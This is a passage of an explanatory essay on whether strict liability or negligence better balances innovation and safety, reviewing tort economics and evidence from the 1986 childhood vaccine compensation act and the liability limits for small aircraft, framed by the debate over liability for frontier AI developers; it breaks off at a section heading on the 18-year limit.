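# Does strict liability slow innovation or improve safety? The evidence and what it means for frontier AI

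## Negligence, strict liability and how their effects are measured

Tort law determines when a person or firm that harms someone else must pay for the harm. It compensates injured people and gives those who create risks a financial reason to reduce them. Under negligence, the usual rule, whoever causes a harm pays only if they failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability they pay even if they were careful. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a survey of the economics of the subject, notes that strict liability applies mainly to especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives.

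People now debate this choice for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Supporters of strict liability expect it to make these companies more careful, while opponents expect it to slow them down and let foreign rivals overtake them. Most of the evidence comes from older industries in which liability rose or fell: vaccines, small aircraft, drugs, implants, medical devices and hazardous industry.

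### The rules

Negligence covers most everyday accidents. In American law, a driver who hits a cyclist pays only if the driver was careless, for example by speeding or looking at a phone. If the driver took reasonable care, the cyclist bears the loss. Courts often judge carelessness by a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which a person should have taken a precaution if its burden was smaller than the probability of the accident multiplied by the size of the loss.

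Blasting, by contrast, is often subject to strict liability. Between October 2004 and August 2005, a contractor set off more than 100 blasts near Vera Dyer's home in Prospect, Maine, the closest about 100 feet away. Her family then found that the middle of the basement floor had dropped by up to three inches. In *Dyer v. Maine Drilling & Blasting* (2009), which appears in Open Casebook's *Strict Liability (For Animals and Abnormally Dangerous Activities)*, Maine's highest court abandoned its requirement that people harmed by blasting prove negligence. The judges reasoned that care cannot remove the danger from blasting, so the cost should fall on those who benefit from it and not on "an unfortunate neighbor". The Dyers still had to prove that the blasting had caused the damage, and a lower court had to decide whether it qualified for strict liability. The court counted at least 41 states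 with some form of strict liability for blasting.

Current American law applies strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. To qualify, an activity must create a highly significant risk even when people take reasonable care, and it must be uncommon. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) accepts the first requirement but rejects the second, because it exempts driving, hunting and the rail transport of chlorine, where accidents are frequent and a better rule would prevent more of them. Some courts have also interpreted "common" broadly enough to include operating a dam and displaying fireworks.

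Strict product liability grew out of cases like *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944), in which a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand while she was moving Coca-Cola into a refrigerator. The Supreme Court of California upheld her award because the jury could infer that the bottler was negligent. Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but thought the inference unnecessary. He argued that a manufacturer should pay for injuries from a defective product even if it was not negligent, because it can anticipate hazards that the public cannot, insure against the rest, and spread the cost over all its customers. The same court adopted strict product liability in 1963, in a case about a power tool. Works in Progress' *Planes, claims and automobiles* (2022) traces its rapid spread through the other states in the 1960s and 1970s.

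### Why a product must still be defective

Strict liability is less strict for products than for explosives. A neighbour harmed by blasting must prove causation and damage, but someone injured while using a product must also prove that it was defective. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law excerpted in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, recognises three kinds of defect: a manufacturing defect, where the item departs from its intended design; a design defect, where a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the danger; and inadequate instructions or warnings.

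The main reason for the defect requirement is that products are involved in almost every accident. A car in perfect order can still crash into a shop. Twerski and Henderson (2009), in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs*, argue that causation alone could not separate good claims from bad, because the car, its tyres and the road all helped to cause the crash. They add that nobody could insure manufacturers against such losses, because users tend to take less care when someone else will pay for an accident, and this moral hazard would be too great. American courts have never adopted liability for products without a defect.

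How strict the rule is in practice depends on the kind of defect. A court can identify a cracked bottle as defective by comparing it with a sound one, without deciding whether the bottler was careless. When the alleged defect is in the design, every unit came out as the manufacturer intended, so the court has to ask whether a safer version was feasible at acceptable cost. That is very nearly Hand's test for negligence. Twerski and Henderson, who drafted this part of the Restatement, say that they built it on Hand's formula and kept the word "negligence" out of the main text because many judges were attached to the phrase "strict liability". They have a stake in the matter, and a minority of states at least profess to use a different test, based on what consumers expect. But *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) also describes product liability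 as a mixture of stricter and more negligence-like standards that varies from state to state. A suit over the design of an aircraft or an implant therefore usually depends on proving something close to carelessness, even if the claim is labelled strict liability.

### Care and activity level

The economic case for strict liability rests on a distinction between how carefully people do a risky thing and how much of it they do. Shavell (1980) worked out the consequences in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. A driver's speed is a matter of care, and the number of miles driven is the activity level. Under negligence, careful drivers don't pay for the accidents they still cause, so they will go out on a whim even though each trip puts pedestrians at some risk. If they are strictly liable, they pay for those accidents and make a trip only if it is worth more than its expected harm. For a business,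 the effect works through prices. Strictly liable taxi drivers would add the expected cost of accidents to their fares, and people would take fewer taxis.

Shavell's 2005 survey gives the algebra. Let *x* be the cost of care on each trip, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of care, and *h* the harm if one happens. Each trip costs society *x + p(x)h* on average, and the best level of care, *x\**, minimizes that sum. Under strict liability the driver bears the whole sum, and so chooses *x\** and adds trips until the benefit of one more falls to *x\* + p(x\*)h*. Under negligence the driver also chooses *x\**, because that much care removes all liability, but adds trips until the benefit of one more falls to *x\** alone. The two rules differ by *p(x\*)h*, the expected harm that remains after reasonable care, which is trivial when care makes an activity nearly safe and large when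 much danger remains, as in blasting.

This result has limits because pedestrians also choose how much to walk. Under strict liability, a careful pedestrian can count on compensation and so has no reason to walk less. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on the parties' care and the harm done can give both sides the right activity level, so the choice of rule depends on whose activity matters more. It also depends on whether the victims are customers or strangers. Restaurant customers who know the risk of food poisoning take it into account when deciding whether to buy a meal, so negligence works as well as strict liability. The argument for strict liability is stronger when customers misjudge the risk, or when the victims are strangers who buy nothing from the business that harms them.

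### A precaution that courts cannot see

Strict liability can also improve care itself. Expected harm is the probability of an accident multiplied by the size of the loss, so a 3% chance of a $100,000 loss is an expected harm of $3,000. Suppose a precaution costs a firm 4 and lowers expected harm from 9 to 3. Society gains 2 if the firm takes the precaution, because it averts 6 in harm. The table shows what the firm would pay, assuming it meets the standard of care in every respect a court can check.

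| Rule | Cost with the precaution | Cost without it | The firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 4 + 3 = 7 | 9 | Takes it |
| Negligence, court can observe the precaution | 4 | 9 | Takes it |
| Negligence, court cannot observe it | 4 | 0 | Skips it |

When a court can observe a precaution and knows what it costs and achieves, negligence and strict liability both work. Otherwise, the negligence standard doesn't include the precaution, and the firm saves 4 by not taking it. Shavell's 2018 article gives many examples, such as a construction firm that keeps an old crane because no one could easily prove it needed a new one, a driver who rarely checks the mirrors, and a blasting company that ignores a new test that the judge doesn't know about. Under strict liability, the court needs to know only who caused the harm and how large it was.

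Negligence is not always the softer rule, though. If courts may misjudge how careful a firm was, it may take excessive care to avoid being found negligent. Strict liability gives the result in the table only if the firm can pay the damages a court could award. A firm that can't, known as judgment-proof, has a weaker incentive to prevent harm.

### A product that benefits people who do not pay for it

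Now suppose a product sold at the best price buyers will pay earns its maker 8 after the cost of reasonable care. It still causes expected harm of 10, but it also yields spillover benefits of 5, meaning benefits to society that the maker cannot charge for. Society therefore gains 8 + 5 − 10 = 3 from the product.

Under negligence, the maker owes nothing because it has taken reasonable care, so it sells the product. Under strict liability, it would owe 10 and earn only 8, so it withdraws the product and society loses the gain of 3. Without the spillover, the product would destroy 2 of value, and strict liability would be right to keep it off the market, where negligence would allow it. Negligence gives the better result in this example only if the spillover is greater than 2.

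Shavell argues that the firm should pay for the harm minus the external benefit. Neither rule does that alone, but strict liability combined with a subsidy equal to the spillover does. In the example, a subsidy of 5 leaves the maker with 8 − 10 + 5 = 3, which equals society's gain, so it sells. This requires a government that can estimate the spillover and is willing to pay for it. Hylton (2006), in *Liability Externalities and the Law*, thinks existing law already makes a rough adjustment, since courts tend to apply negligence where external harms and benefits are roughly in balance and strict liability where the harms far outweigh the benefits. External benefits are harder to estimate for frontier AI than for driving, and scholars disagree even about driving. Robert Cooter and Ariel Porat put its external benefit at zero, and Hylton replied that it must be positive because busy roads deter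 highwaymen.

### Why theory does not settle the effect on innovation

In both examples the technology stays the same. When firms can invent new products, liability can either discourage or encourage innovation. The better-known effect is the "chilling effect", in which a firm that fears large damages awards may not develop a risky new product, even if it would be better than the old one. The business scholar Michael Porter wrote in 1990 that American product liability was "so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation". But higher liability also makes the old product more expensive to keep selling, which raises the return on developing a safer replacement.

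Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, put the two effects into a small model. A technology brings a profit *b* and injures someone with probability *r*, and each injury costs the firm *H* in expected liability, so the technology is worth *b − rH* to the firm. The firm then decides how much effort to put into replacing its old technology with a new one. Under their assumptions about the cost of research, the best effort, which equals the chance of success, is:

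effort = [*b*(new) − *b*(old)] + [*r*(old) − *r*(new)] × *H*

In an invented example, the old product has a profit of 0.40 and an injury probability of 0.30. One replacement is much more profitable but riskier, with a profit of 0.60 and an injury probability of 0.40. Another is only slightly more profitable but far safer, at 0.45 and 0.10. When *H* is 0.5, each replacement justifies an effort of 0.15. If *H* doubles to 1, the justified effort falls to 0.10 for the riskier replacement and rises to 0.25 for the safer one.

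Higher liability therefore reduces innovation if most of an industry's promising projects are riskier than its current products, and increases it if most are safer. Projects with very large expected profits will mostly go ahead regardless, so liability mainly affects marginal ones. A fall in innovation is not necessarily a loss to society, because some of the missing products may have done more harm than good.

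Models that compare the two rules also give different results. *Car accidents in the age of robots* (De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues, 2021) models driverless cars and finds that strict liability leads to more efficient research spending than negligence. In *Innovation and diffusion in risky industries under liability law*, which considers new technologies that change both the cost of prevention and the probability of an accident, the better rule depends on the type of innovation and on the regulator's behaviour. *Innovative Negligence Rules* (Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni, 2014) finds that negligence can lead to too much or too little adoption of a new safety technology when courts cannot verify what it costs to adopt.

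### What researchers count

The question is therefore empirical, but every available measure of innovation is a proxy. Patents are the most common because their records go back decades and sort inventions by technology. But many patented ideas never become products, and some valuable products involve few patents. In medicine, researchers can also count clinical trials, which show that a firm is committing money to a particular candidate, or applications for regulatory approval. Spending on research and development (R&D) is an input, not a result, and a firm may raise it to redesign old products for safety. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) uses both R&D intensity (R&D relative to a firm's size) and the introduction of new products.

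Safety is no easier to measure. Accident counts must be divided by a measure of activity, such as hours flown, or a shrinking industry will look like a safer one. Doctors and firms report injuries and malfunctions, known as adverse events, to regulators. These reports can rise because a product has become more dangerous or because a lawsuit has made people more alert. Withdrawing a product ends the injuries it causes, but its former users may switch to something more dangerous, and a study of the withdrawn product alone will miss that harm.

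Liability exposure is the total cost a firm can expect from claims, including damages, legal defence, insurance and uncertainty, so even a firm that wins every case can have substantial exposure. Some popular measures of it are misleading. Aircraft makers used to quote the cost of liability insurance per plane delivered, but the insurance also covers planes sold years earlier. In an example from Works in Progress, a maker has 50,000 planes in use and its sales fall from 5,000 a year to 500. Its total insurance bill might barely change, but the cost per plane delivered rises tenfold. The fall in sales causes this increase, so the figure doesn't show that liability reduced sales.

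Even with good measures, researchers cannot observe what would have happened without the change in liability. They usually estimate it with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in an unaffected one. Suppose patents for a kind of device newly exposed to lawsuits fall from 100 a year to 90, while patents for similar devices without the new exposure rise from 100 to 120. A before-and-after comparison gives a fall of 10. Difference-in-differences gives (90 − 100) − (120 − 100) = −30, because it assumes that patents in the affected group would also have risen by 20.

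The method's main assumption is that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the change in liability. Researchers cannot test this directly, but they can check whether the groups moved together beforehand. Galasso and Luo compared medical implants with other devices and found parallel trends before 1990, when liability fears rose. Even when earlier trends match, some other event could have affected only one group at the same time. The change in liability may also affect the comparison group indirectly. If firms move researchers from the exposed devices to the others, measured innovation falls in the first group and rises in the second, so the method exaggerates the overall loss of innovation.

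### More exposure is not the same as strict liability

A more basic problem is that most of these studies compare more liability exposure with less, and few compare strict liability with negligence. The work that Galasso and Luo review uses differences in insurance costs, state limits on damages for pain and suffering, and a sudden wave of lawsuits. Other research uses laws that block suits against products with federal approval, end the right to sue a fixed time after a sale, or move claims to a compensation fund. All of these change how often or how much firms pay, but none moves an industry from negligence to strict liability.

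The difference matters because exposure can rise in ways that have little to do with the advantages economists claim for strict liability. If a state abolishes its limit on damages but keeps negligence, and its courts are accurate, a firm that already takes reasonable care owes nothing before or after the change. It has no new reason to adopt precautions that courts cannot see or to sell less of a dangerous product. Strict liability would give it a reason to do both. Real courts make mistakes, and lawsuits cost money even for the winner, so the careful firm would probably respond to the higher damages, but partly out of fear of error. Evidence that this fear drives products off the market is a reason to worry about unpredictable litigation, but it is weaker evidence about a strict rule with predictable damages.

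Maine's 2009 decision on blasting came closer to the right kind of change, because it allowed strict liability claims where families previously had to prove negligence. But it left courts to decide case by case which blasting qualifies. The judges also expected strict liability to add little to firms' costs, because the state and many towns already required blasters to carry liability insurance.

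## Childhood vaccines and the 1986 compensation act

In 1986 Congress moved most American lawsuits over childhood vaccines out of the ordinary courts and into a compensation fund. Because the change came at a known date and covered only some vaccines, economists have been able to compare prices, research and reported injuries before and after it.

### Lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine

The lawsuits centred on DPT, a combined vaccine against diphtheria, pertussis (whooping cough) and tetanus. Parents blamed its pertussis component for convulsions and other neurological illness in their children. They could sue the maker for producing a bad batch, failing to warn of the danger, or not selling a safer version. Between 1980 and 1984, the number of suits against three DPT makers rose from 4 to 73, and the average sum claimed rose from $10.8 million to $46.5 million (Kim, Demir and colleagues,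 2023, *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry?*).

Companies paid far less than families claimed. *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* (Philipson, Sun and Goldman, 2009) puts the total claimed in vaccine suits between 1980 and 1986 at $3.6 billion, but the average payment per claim in the first half of the decade was about $420,000 in 2008 dollars. A company deciding whether to stay in the market still had to consider the worst case. *Siri Testimony*, given to a Senate committee by a critic of the 1986 act, quotes a later Supreme Court opinion that reports one DPT maker's estimate of its potential liability as 200 times its annual sales. By 1986 only two companies made DPT, and only one each made polio vaccine and MMR, the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella.

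*Changing Rules in Tort Law and the Market for Childhood Vaccines* (1994), by the economist Richard Manning, estimates how much lawsuits added to the price of the DPT vaccine by comparing it with DT. DT was essentially the same vaccine without the pertussis component, and it attracted few suits. In 1975 a dose of DPT cost 76 cents and a dose of DT cost 74 cents, and the gap stayed about that small until 1982. DPT then became much more expensive than DT, and Manning treated the new gap as the cost of liability. According to Philipson and colleagues, the gap peaked in 1986 at $14.58, or nearly 96% of the price of DPT, though elsewhere in the same paper they give Manning's figure as up to 90%.

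Either figure would make litigation the main cause of the price rise. The method may somewhat overstate litigation's share, because with so few makers left, part of the gap could have been extra profit from weak competition.

It is harder to say how many manufacturers the lawsuits drove out. Reason's *We Lost the Lyme Vaccine*, an opinion article, blames the lawsuits, but it reports that the number of vaccine makers had already fallen from 26 in 1967 to 17 in 1980, before most of the DPT suits. It also reports a further drop to 8 by 1996, years after the fund had opened. Regulatory costs were rising over the same period, and vaccines earned less than other drugs. A Harvard student paper, *The National Childhood Vaccine Act* (1994), pointed out that Congress had assumed the industry's explanation was right. If that explanation was wrong, Congress had given up an incentive to develop safer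 vaccines without fixing the shortage.

### How the fund replaced most lawsuits

The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act took effect on October 1, 1988. Anyone who believes a covered vaccine injured them must now petition the US Court of Federal Claims before suing a manufacturer. The claim is against the federal government, and a judicial officer called a special master decides it. Compensation is no-fault, so the petitioner does not have to show that anyone was careless or that the vaccine was defective.

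The law presumes that a vaccine caused an injury if the injury matches an official table, which lists conditions and time limits for each vaccine. History of Vaccines' *Vaccine injury compensation programs* gives the example of brachial neuritis, a nerve inflammation affecting the shoulder and arm, starting within 28 days of a tetanus vaccine. For other injuries, petitioners must prove that the vaccine was the cause. Successful petitioners receive their medical costs and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The fund also pays petitioners' lawyers, even in most cases that fail.

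A tax on each dose finances the awards. At first it roughly matched each vaccine's expected liability cost, $4.56 for DPT and 6 cents for DT. In Shavell's terms, the early tax dealt with the activity level, because the price of each vaccine included its expected harm. It did little to encourage care, because it depended on the type of vaccine and not on the manufacturer's record. Since 1998 the tax has been 75 cents for each disease a vaccine covers, so the price no longer reflects the vaccine's risk.

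Petitioners who accept an award give up the right to sue the manufacturer. Those who lose or reject an award can still sue, but the act makes their case much harder to win. Under the U.S. Code's *Standards of responsibility*, state law applies, except that a manufacturer is not liable for side effects that were "unavoidable" even though it prepared the vaccine properly and gave proper warnings. Warnings that met federal requirements are presumed proper. According to FindLaw, the exceptions include cases with clear and convincing evidence that the manufacturer failed to take due care even though it complied with the regulations. The manufacturer also has no duty to warn patients directly.

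A family could argue that a side effect was not "unavoidable" under the act if the company could have sold a safer vaccine, as the Bruesewitz family did about the DPT vaccine their daughter had received. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2011) rejected this argument by six votes to two, holding that the act blocks every claim that a vaccine's design was defective. This is an example of preemption, the rule that federal approval or regulation blocks lawsuits under state law. The Court had already applied preemption to some medical devices.

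Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that design suits compensate victims and prompt better designs, and that the act had provided for both by other means. He described the act as a bargain in which manufacturers pay for compensation through the tax and in return avoid expensive suits and the occasional huge verdict. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that nobody would then make sure manufacturers adopted safer designs as the science improved. SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* said the ruling had probably ended thousands of claims by parents who blamed vaccines for autism.

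Families can still sue over a badly made batch after going through the compensation fund. The act restricted design claims, which are closer to negligence, and left more of the strict part of product liability in place. Its results are therefore better evidence about litigation over design and warnings than about strict liability itself.

The fund seems to be a clear improvement in getting money to injured people. Manning estimated that before the act, companies spent between $7 and $22 on legal and administrative costs for every dollar that reached a patient. From 1989 to 2009 the fund paid about $2.3 billion in compensation and about $140 million to lawyers, although the second figure excludes the cost of running the program and of any cases that still went to trial. *Tort Immunity Waiver for Vaccine Injuries* (2025) counts 28,595 petitions since 1988, of which 11,925 led to compensation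 and 12,996 were dismissed.

### Does liability add anything when a regulator already sets the standard?

Philipson and colleagues used the fund to test a general argument about liability and regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires companies to prove that a drug or vaccine is safe and effective before they sell it. If the FDA demands more safety than the fear of lawsuits would produce, liability raises the price without making the product safer.

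Suppose, for example, that a vaccine maker can choose between three levels of safety, each with a production cost and an expected liability cost per dose.

| Level of safety | Production cost | Expected liability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Medium | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| High | 7 | 1 | 8 |

With liability and no regulator, the company chooses medium safety because its total cost is lowest there. If the FDA requires high safety, the company supplies it with or without liability, and abolishing liability only cuts the company's cost from 8 to 7. If the FDA requires only low safety, abolishing liability moves the company from medium to low. Abolishing liability therefore reduces safety only when the regulator requires less than the company would choose under liability.

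Philipson and colleagues think it usually is, because companies seldom run more trials than the FDA demands and plaintiffs rarely accuse them of breaking its rules. They also assume that FDA approval informs patients about risk, so a higher price is no longer needed to discourage overuse of a dangerous product. They concede that liability may still help where the FDA enforces its rules badly. Another weakness is that their model holds the standard fixed. A company that knows how to make a safer vaccine than the approved one has less reason to do so if nobody can sue over the old one. Philipson and colleagues leave that effect on research to later work.

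Their evidence on prices supports the argument. Between 1988 and 1995, the pre-tax price of DPT fell by 34%, from $11.78 to $7.73 in 2008 dollars. The prices of the measles, mumps, rubella and MMR vaccines, which had also faced heavy liability, fell by between 22% and 31%. The prices of the DT and oral polio vaccines, which had faced little liability, stayed level or rose. The results were similar with the tax included. Kim and colleagues also estimate a fall in price using a difference-in-differences comparison, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

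Philipson and colleagues also calculate that the lower price of DPT had raised its total benefit to buyers and sellers by 11% by 1995. This estimate is less convincing because they assume that a 1% price cut raises sales by 1.25%, a figure that comes from ordinary drugs losing patent protection. Every state required children to have these vaccines before attending school, so demand probably responded much less to price.

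### Two studies of safety with opposite results

To see whether vaccines became more dangerous, Philipson and colleagues compared five childhood vaccines introduced before the fund with eight introduced after it. They divided the number of adverse event reports in the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), a federal database to which anyone can report, by the number of children at the recommended ages. The older vaccines averaged 15.4 reports per 100,000 children and the newer ones 9.3, but the difference was not statistically significant. They concluded that the fund had lowered prices without affecting safety.

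DeLong (2017), in *Is “Delitigation” Associated with a Change in Product Safety?*, reached the opposite conclusion. DeLong's 2013 conference abstract compares eight vaccines licensed before the act with 21 licensed afterwards, again dividing adverse events by the population covered, and reports twice the incidence for the newer group. The published study also finds a significantly higher incidence for the newer group and attributes it to the act using an Oaxaca decomposition, which splits the difference between two groups into a part explained by their measured characteristics and an unexplained part. The unexplained part shows the effect of the act only if the groups did not differ in some other unmeasured way that affects the incidence.

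Neither study measures safety well. Reports to VAERS do not establish that a vaccine caused the reported illness, and people report more when a vaccine is in the news. *Vaccine adverse event reporting system reporting source* (2006) shows that litigation-related reports distorted trends in the database. VAERS opened only in 1990, so it missed the early years of the older vaccines, when doctors were still learning what to expect from them.

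Philipson and colleagues' figures for whooping cough vaccines show how badly the measure can mislead. They give 8.4 reports per 100,000 children for DTaP, a later vaccine they describe as a safer version of DPT, but only 4.4 for DPT. DPT's rate is lower partly because they divide its reports by 465 million children, more than the 412 million they use for DTaP. Many of those 465 million cannot have received DPT, which DTaP replaced in the mid-1990s.

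The highest rates in the two groups are almost equal, at 31.6 for MMR and 30.4 for the chickenpox vaccine, so each average also depends heavily on which other vaccines are in the group. With only 13 vaccines, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that nothing changed. The published averages and spreads are compatible with anything from about 20 fewer reports per 100,000 for the newer vaccines to about 7 more.

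DeLong's larger sample should give a more precise estimate, but the mix of diseases or reporting habits could also explain its result. A better test would follow successive vaccines against the same disease and count only injuries that doctors had confirmed. Until someone runs that test, the act's effect on safety is unknown. The argument that the act did no harm rests mainly on the strength of FDA regulation.

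### New trials and more doses

Finkelstein (2003), in *Health Policy and Technological Change*, studied whether companies develop more vaccines when the expected return rises. She looked at three policies, one of which was the compensation fund, which covered vaccines against polio, diphtheria, tetanus, whooping cough, measles, mumps and rubella. The other two enlarged the market. They were a 1991 recommendation that all infants receive the hepatitis B vaccine and a 1993 decision that Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, would pay the full cost of flu vaccination. She compared new clinical trials for these diseases with those for up to 26 others between 1983 and 1999.

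On average, the three policies added 1.2 to 1.3 new trials per disease per year to a baseline of about 0.5. Finkelstein separately estimates 0.77 to 0.84 extra trials a year for the fund and 1.6 to 1.8 for the two policies that raised demand. The average is often quoted as the fund's effect, which overstates it.

Even the smaller estimate calls for caution. Trials rose for whooping cough and for diphtheria and tetanus, but not for polio or MMR, and differences in liability don't explain this pattern. In 1988 the tax, which then reflected expected liability, made up 19% of the price of MMR and 8% of the price of DT. Finkelstein counts a trial of a combined vaccine once for each disease group it covers, so new vaccines of the DPT type probably explain much of the rise for diphtheria and tetanus. If so, the result for the fund depends largely on whooping cough. Trials for that disease might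 have risen without the fund, because the Institute of Medicine had already judged an improved vaccine feasible in 1985. However, Finkelstein found similar effects for the three policies together when she compared them with other diseases on the Institute's list.

In Galasso and Luo's model, heavy liability for an old product gives companies a reason to replace it with a safer one. Yet after the fund lifted most of the liability for DPT, companies ran more trials of whooping cough vaccines that might replace it. The prospect of selling a new vaccine without being sued seems to have mattered more than escaping suits over the old one.

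The extra trials brought existing science closer to market. Finkelstein found no effect of the three policies on patents or animal testing, where new technologies usually begin, though her data on animal testing were less reliable. DeLong (2018), in *Can 'delitigation' transform an industry?*, found that investors rewarded companies more for licensing a new vaccine after the act than before it. But investors also rewarded vaccine makers more for licensing other new drugs, which the act did not protect, so something other than the act may explain the increase.

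Kim and colleagues later studied 25 types of vaccine from 1980 to 1995 and added data on the number of doses. They also examined Medicare's coverage of hepatitis B vaccination from 1984 and flu vaccination from 1993, which raised demand.

| Estimated annual effect | 1986 act | Policies that raised demand |
|---|---|---|
| New trials per disease (Finkelstein) | 0.77 to 0.84 more | 1.6 to 1.8 more |
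| New trials per vaccine type (Kim and colleagues) | No clear effect | About 3 more |
| Doses per vaccine type (Kim and colleagues) | About 4 million more | Up to 20 million more |

Most of the rise in doses under the act came in its third year or later. The two studies disagree about whether the act increased trials, possibly because Finkelstein's data run four years longer and she counts combined vaccines, which Kim and colleagues mostly leave out.

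The comparison group in the later study is also doubtful. It includes the separate measles, mumps and rubella vaccines, which carried the fund's tax and, according to Philipson and colleagues, fell in price after 1988. If the act helped those vaccines too, the comparison understates its effect on trials. The comparison could also overstate the effect on doses, because doctors who switched from the separate vaccines to MMR would have lowered output in the comparison group and raised it in the other. Both studies still find that raising demand did more for research than cutting liability.

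### Why vaccines are a special case

Vaccines earn steady but modest profits. The federal government bought 60% of childhood doses in 1997, and a buyer of that size holds prices down. When margins are thin, even a moderate liability cost can make a product not worth selling.

Vaccines also have very few producers. Finkelstein reports that four firms had over 95% of the American market. Companies have to start building a factory before the FDA approves a vaccine, which discourages newcomers. Rivals can replace a firm that leaves an industry of dozens, but when DPT was down to two makers, one more departure could have left children without the vaccine.

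Vaccination slows the spread of diseases such as whooping cough and measles, so it also protects people who are not vaccinated, and many of them would have suffered if vaccines had left the market. Full liability can drive a useful product off the market when it has a large spillover benefit like this. Shavell would keep the liability and add a subsidy, but Congress replaced the suits with a fund that vaccine buyers pay for.

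Parents who must vaccinate a child before school cannot weigh the risk and decline, so there is a strong fairness case for compensating the few children who are injured. *Tort Immunity Waiver for Vaccine Injuries* cites Michelle Mello, who argues that everyone else benefits from the protection without bearing the cost of the injuries. Compensation also does not make users careless, since a child can do nothing to make an injection safer. Most industries do not have mandated demand, and their customers can often prevent accidents by taking care.

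### The withdrawn Lyme disease vaccine

Supporters of liability protection often point to LYMErix, a vaccine that was 76% effective against Lyme disease. The FDA approved it in 1998, but the compensation fund did not cover it because health officials did not recommend it for routine use. In 1999 a law firm filed a class action on behalf of 121 people who said the vaccine had given them arthritis and other illnesses. An FDA review in 2001 found no proof that the vaccine was dangerous, but the manufacturer, SmithKline Beecham, withdrew it in 2002. The company settled the next year, paying $1 million in legal fees and nothing to the people who had sued.

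The manufacturer said it withdrew LYMErix because of poor sales, while Reason's article blames lawyers alone for destroying a good product. The two explanations are hard to separate because, without a routine recommendation, LYMErix had neither protection from suits nor the steady demand that other vaccines have. The lawsuits may also have hurt sales by frightening patients. The case is consistent with a chilling effect, but it cannot show that the vaccine would have survived if the fund had covered it.

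### Emergency vaccines and the attempt to restore lawsuits

The government has given vaccine makers stronger protection in emergencies. When it planned mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976, it agreed to cover the companies' liability, and injured people could sue only the federal government. The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 lets the health secretary protect the makers of vaccines and other countermeasures from almost all suits by declaring an emergency, with an exception for willful misconduct.

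A separate fund compensates people injured by these products, but it is much less generous. By June 2025 it had received 13,836 claims about COVID-19 vaccines, decided 4,413 and found 79 eligible for payment. It does not pay lawyers' fees, and claimants cannot appeal to a court. Laws that protect manufacturers from lawsuits can therefore provide injured people with substantial compensation, as they do for childhood vaccines, or with very little.

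Anger about COVID-19 claims helped to produce the *End the Vaccine Carveout Act*, which Senators Rand Paul and Mike Lee introduced in February 2026. The bill would let people sue vaccine makers without petitioning the fund first. They could sue and petition at the same time, but an award in either case would end the other. The bill would also repeal the rule on unavoidable side effects that the Supreme Court interpreted in *Bruesewitz*, and remove COVID-19 vaccines from the PREP Act.

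Paul called the current system "cronyism", and Lee argued that it denies injured people their right to a jury trial, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mike Lee and Rand Paul aim to repeal vaccine maker liability shield* (2026). The drug industry's trade group replied that changing the program could threaten patients' access to vaccines. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has suggested adding autism to the injuries the fund covers, which would increase claims on the fund without changing the law on lawsuits.

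The experience of the 1980s partly supports the industry's warning, since five companies now dominate the American market and the bill would bring back the design-defect lawsuits that once made the DPT vaccine so expensive. Unlike under the old system, manufacturers would face these lawsuits while also paying the tax that finances the compensation fund, because the bill keeps the fund and does not repeal the tax. In *Bruesewitz*, Scalia wrote that this combination would hardly have brought companies back into the market.

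## Small aircraft and the 1994 limit on lawsuits

American manufacturers shipped about 18,000 private and business aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994. They blamed lawsuits, and in 1994 Congress ended their liability for most accidents in planes more than 18 years old. Because the law treated older planes differently from newer ones of the same model, economists could compare the two to see whether pilots changed their behaviour after losing the right to sue.

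### The manufacturers' explanation

Small aircraft belong to general aviation, which covers all civil flying except the airlines. Most are single-engine piston planes that people fly for pleasure or business. Claims and legal defence cost the industry $24 million in 1976 and $210 million in 1986, according to a study that the manufacturers' trade association commissioned. *General Aviation* (2001), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, cites these figures.

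Cessna, one of the three main manufacturers, stopped making piston aircraft in 1986, and its chief executive later said that unlimited exposure to lawsuits was the only reason. Piper filed for bankruptcy in 1991. Beech studied 203 crashes over four years, and federal investigators had not blamed any of them on a defect in design or manufacture. Yet *Tort Reform & GARA* (Rodriguez, 2005) reports that the average claim against Beech was $10 million, and that Beech spent an average of $530,000 on each even though it won most of the cases.

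Some of the suits were weak. *Waypoints Looking Back*, an article from AOPA, the main pilots' association, describes a $4.5 million claim against Cessna and several of its suppliers after a drunk pilot crashed. The case settled for $50,000 after four years of litigation.

Lawsuits also took up engineers' time. *General Aviation Engineering in a Product Liability Environment* (Peterman, 1994) gives the industry's view. For one company's line of engines, litigation costs from 1982 to 1992 averaged 51% of the company's spending on designing, developing and certifying its products. At least one manufacturer removed useful advice from its manuals, such as how a pilot without instrument training could get out of a cloud, because lawyers had argued that such advice encouraged pilots to fly into danger.

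Before 1985, the aircraft supplier Unison Industries was working on an electronic ignition system to replace the magneto, an old but reliable device in most piston aircraft. It told Congress that it had decided not to sell the new system because plaintiffs could have used it to question the magnetos already in service. After the 1994 act, Unison spent $3 million on development and brought electronic ignition to market. In Galasso and Luo's model, heavy liability for an old product is a reason to replace it. But Unison could not remove the magnetos already installed in thousands of planes, and selling a better product might have made them harder to defend in court.

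### The long tail and the 18-year limit

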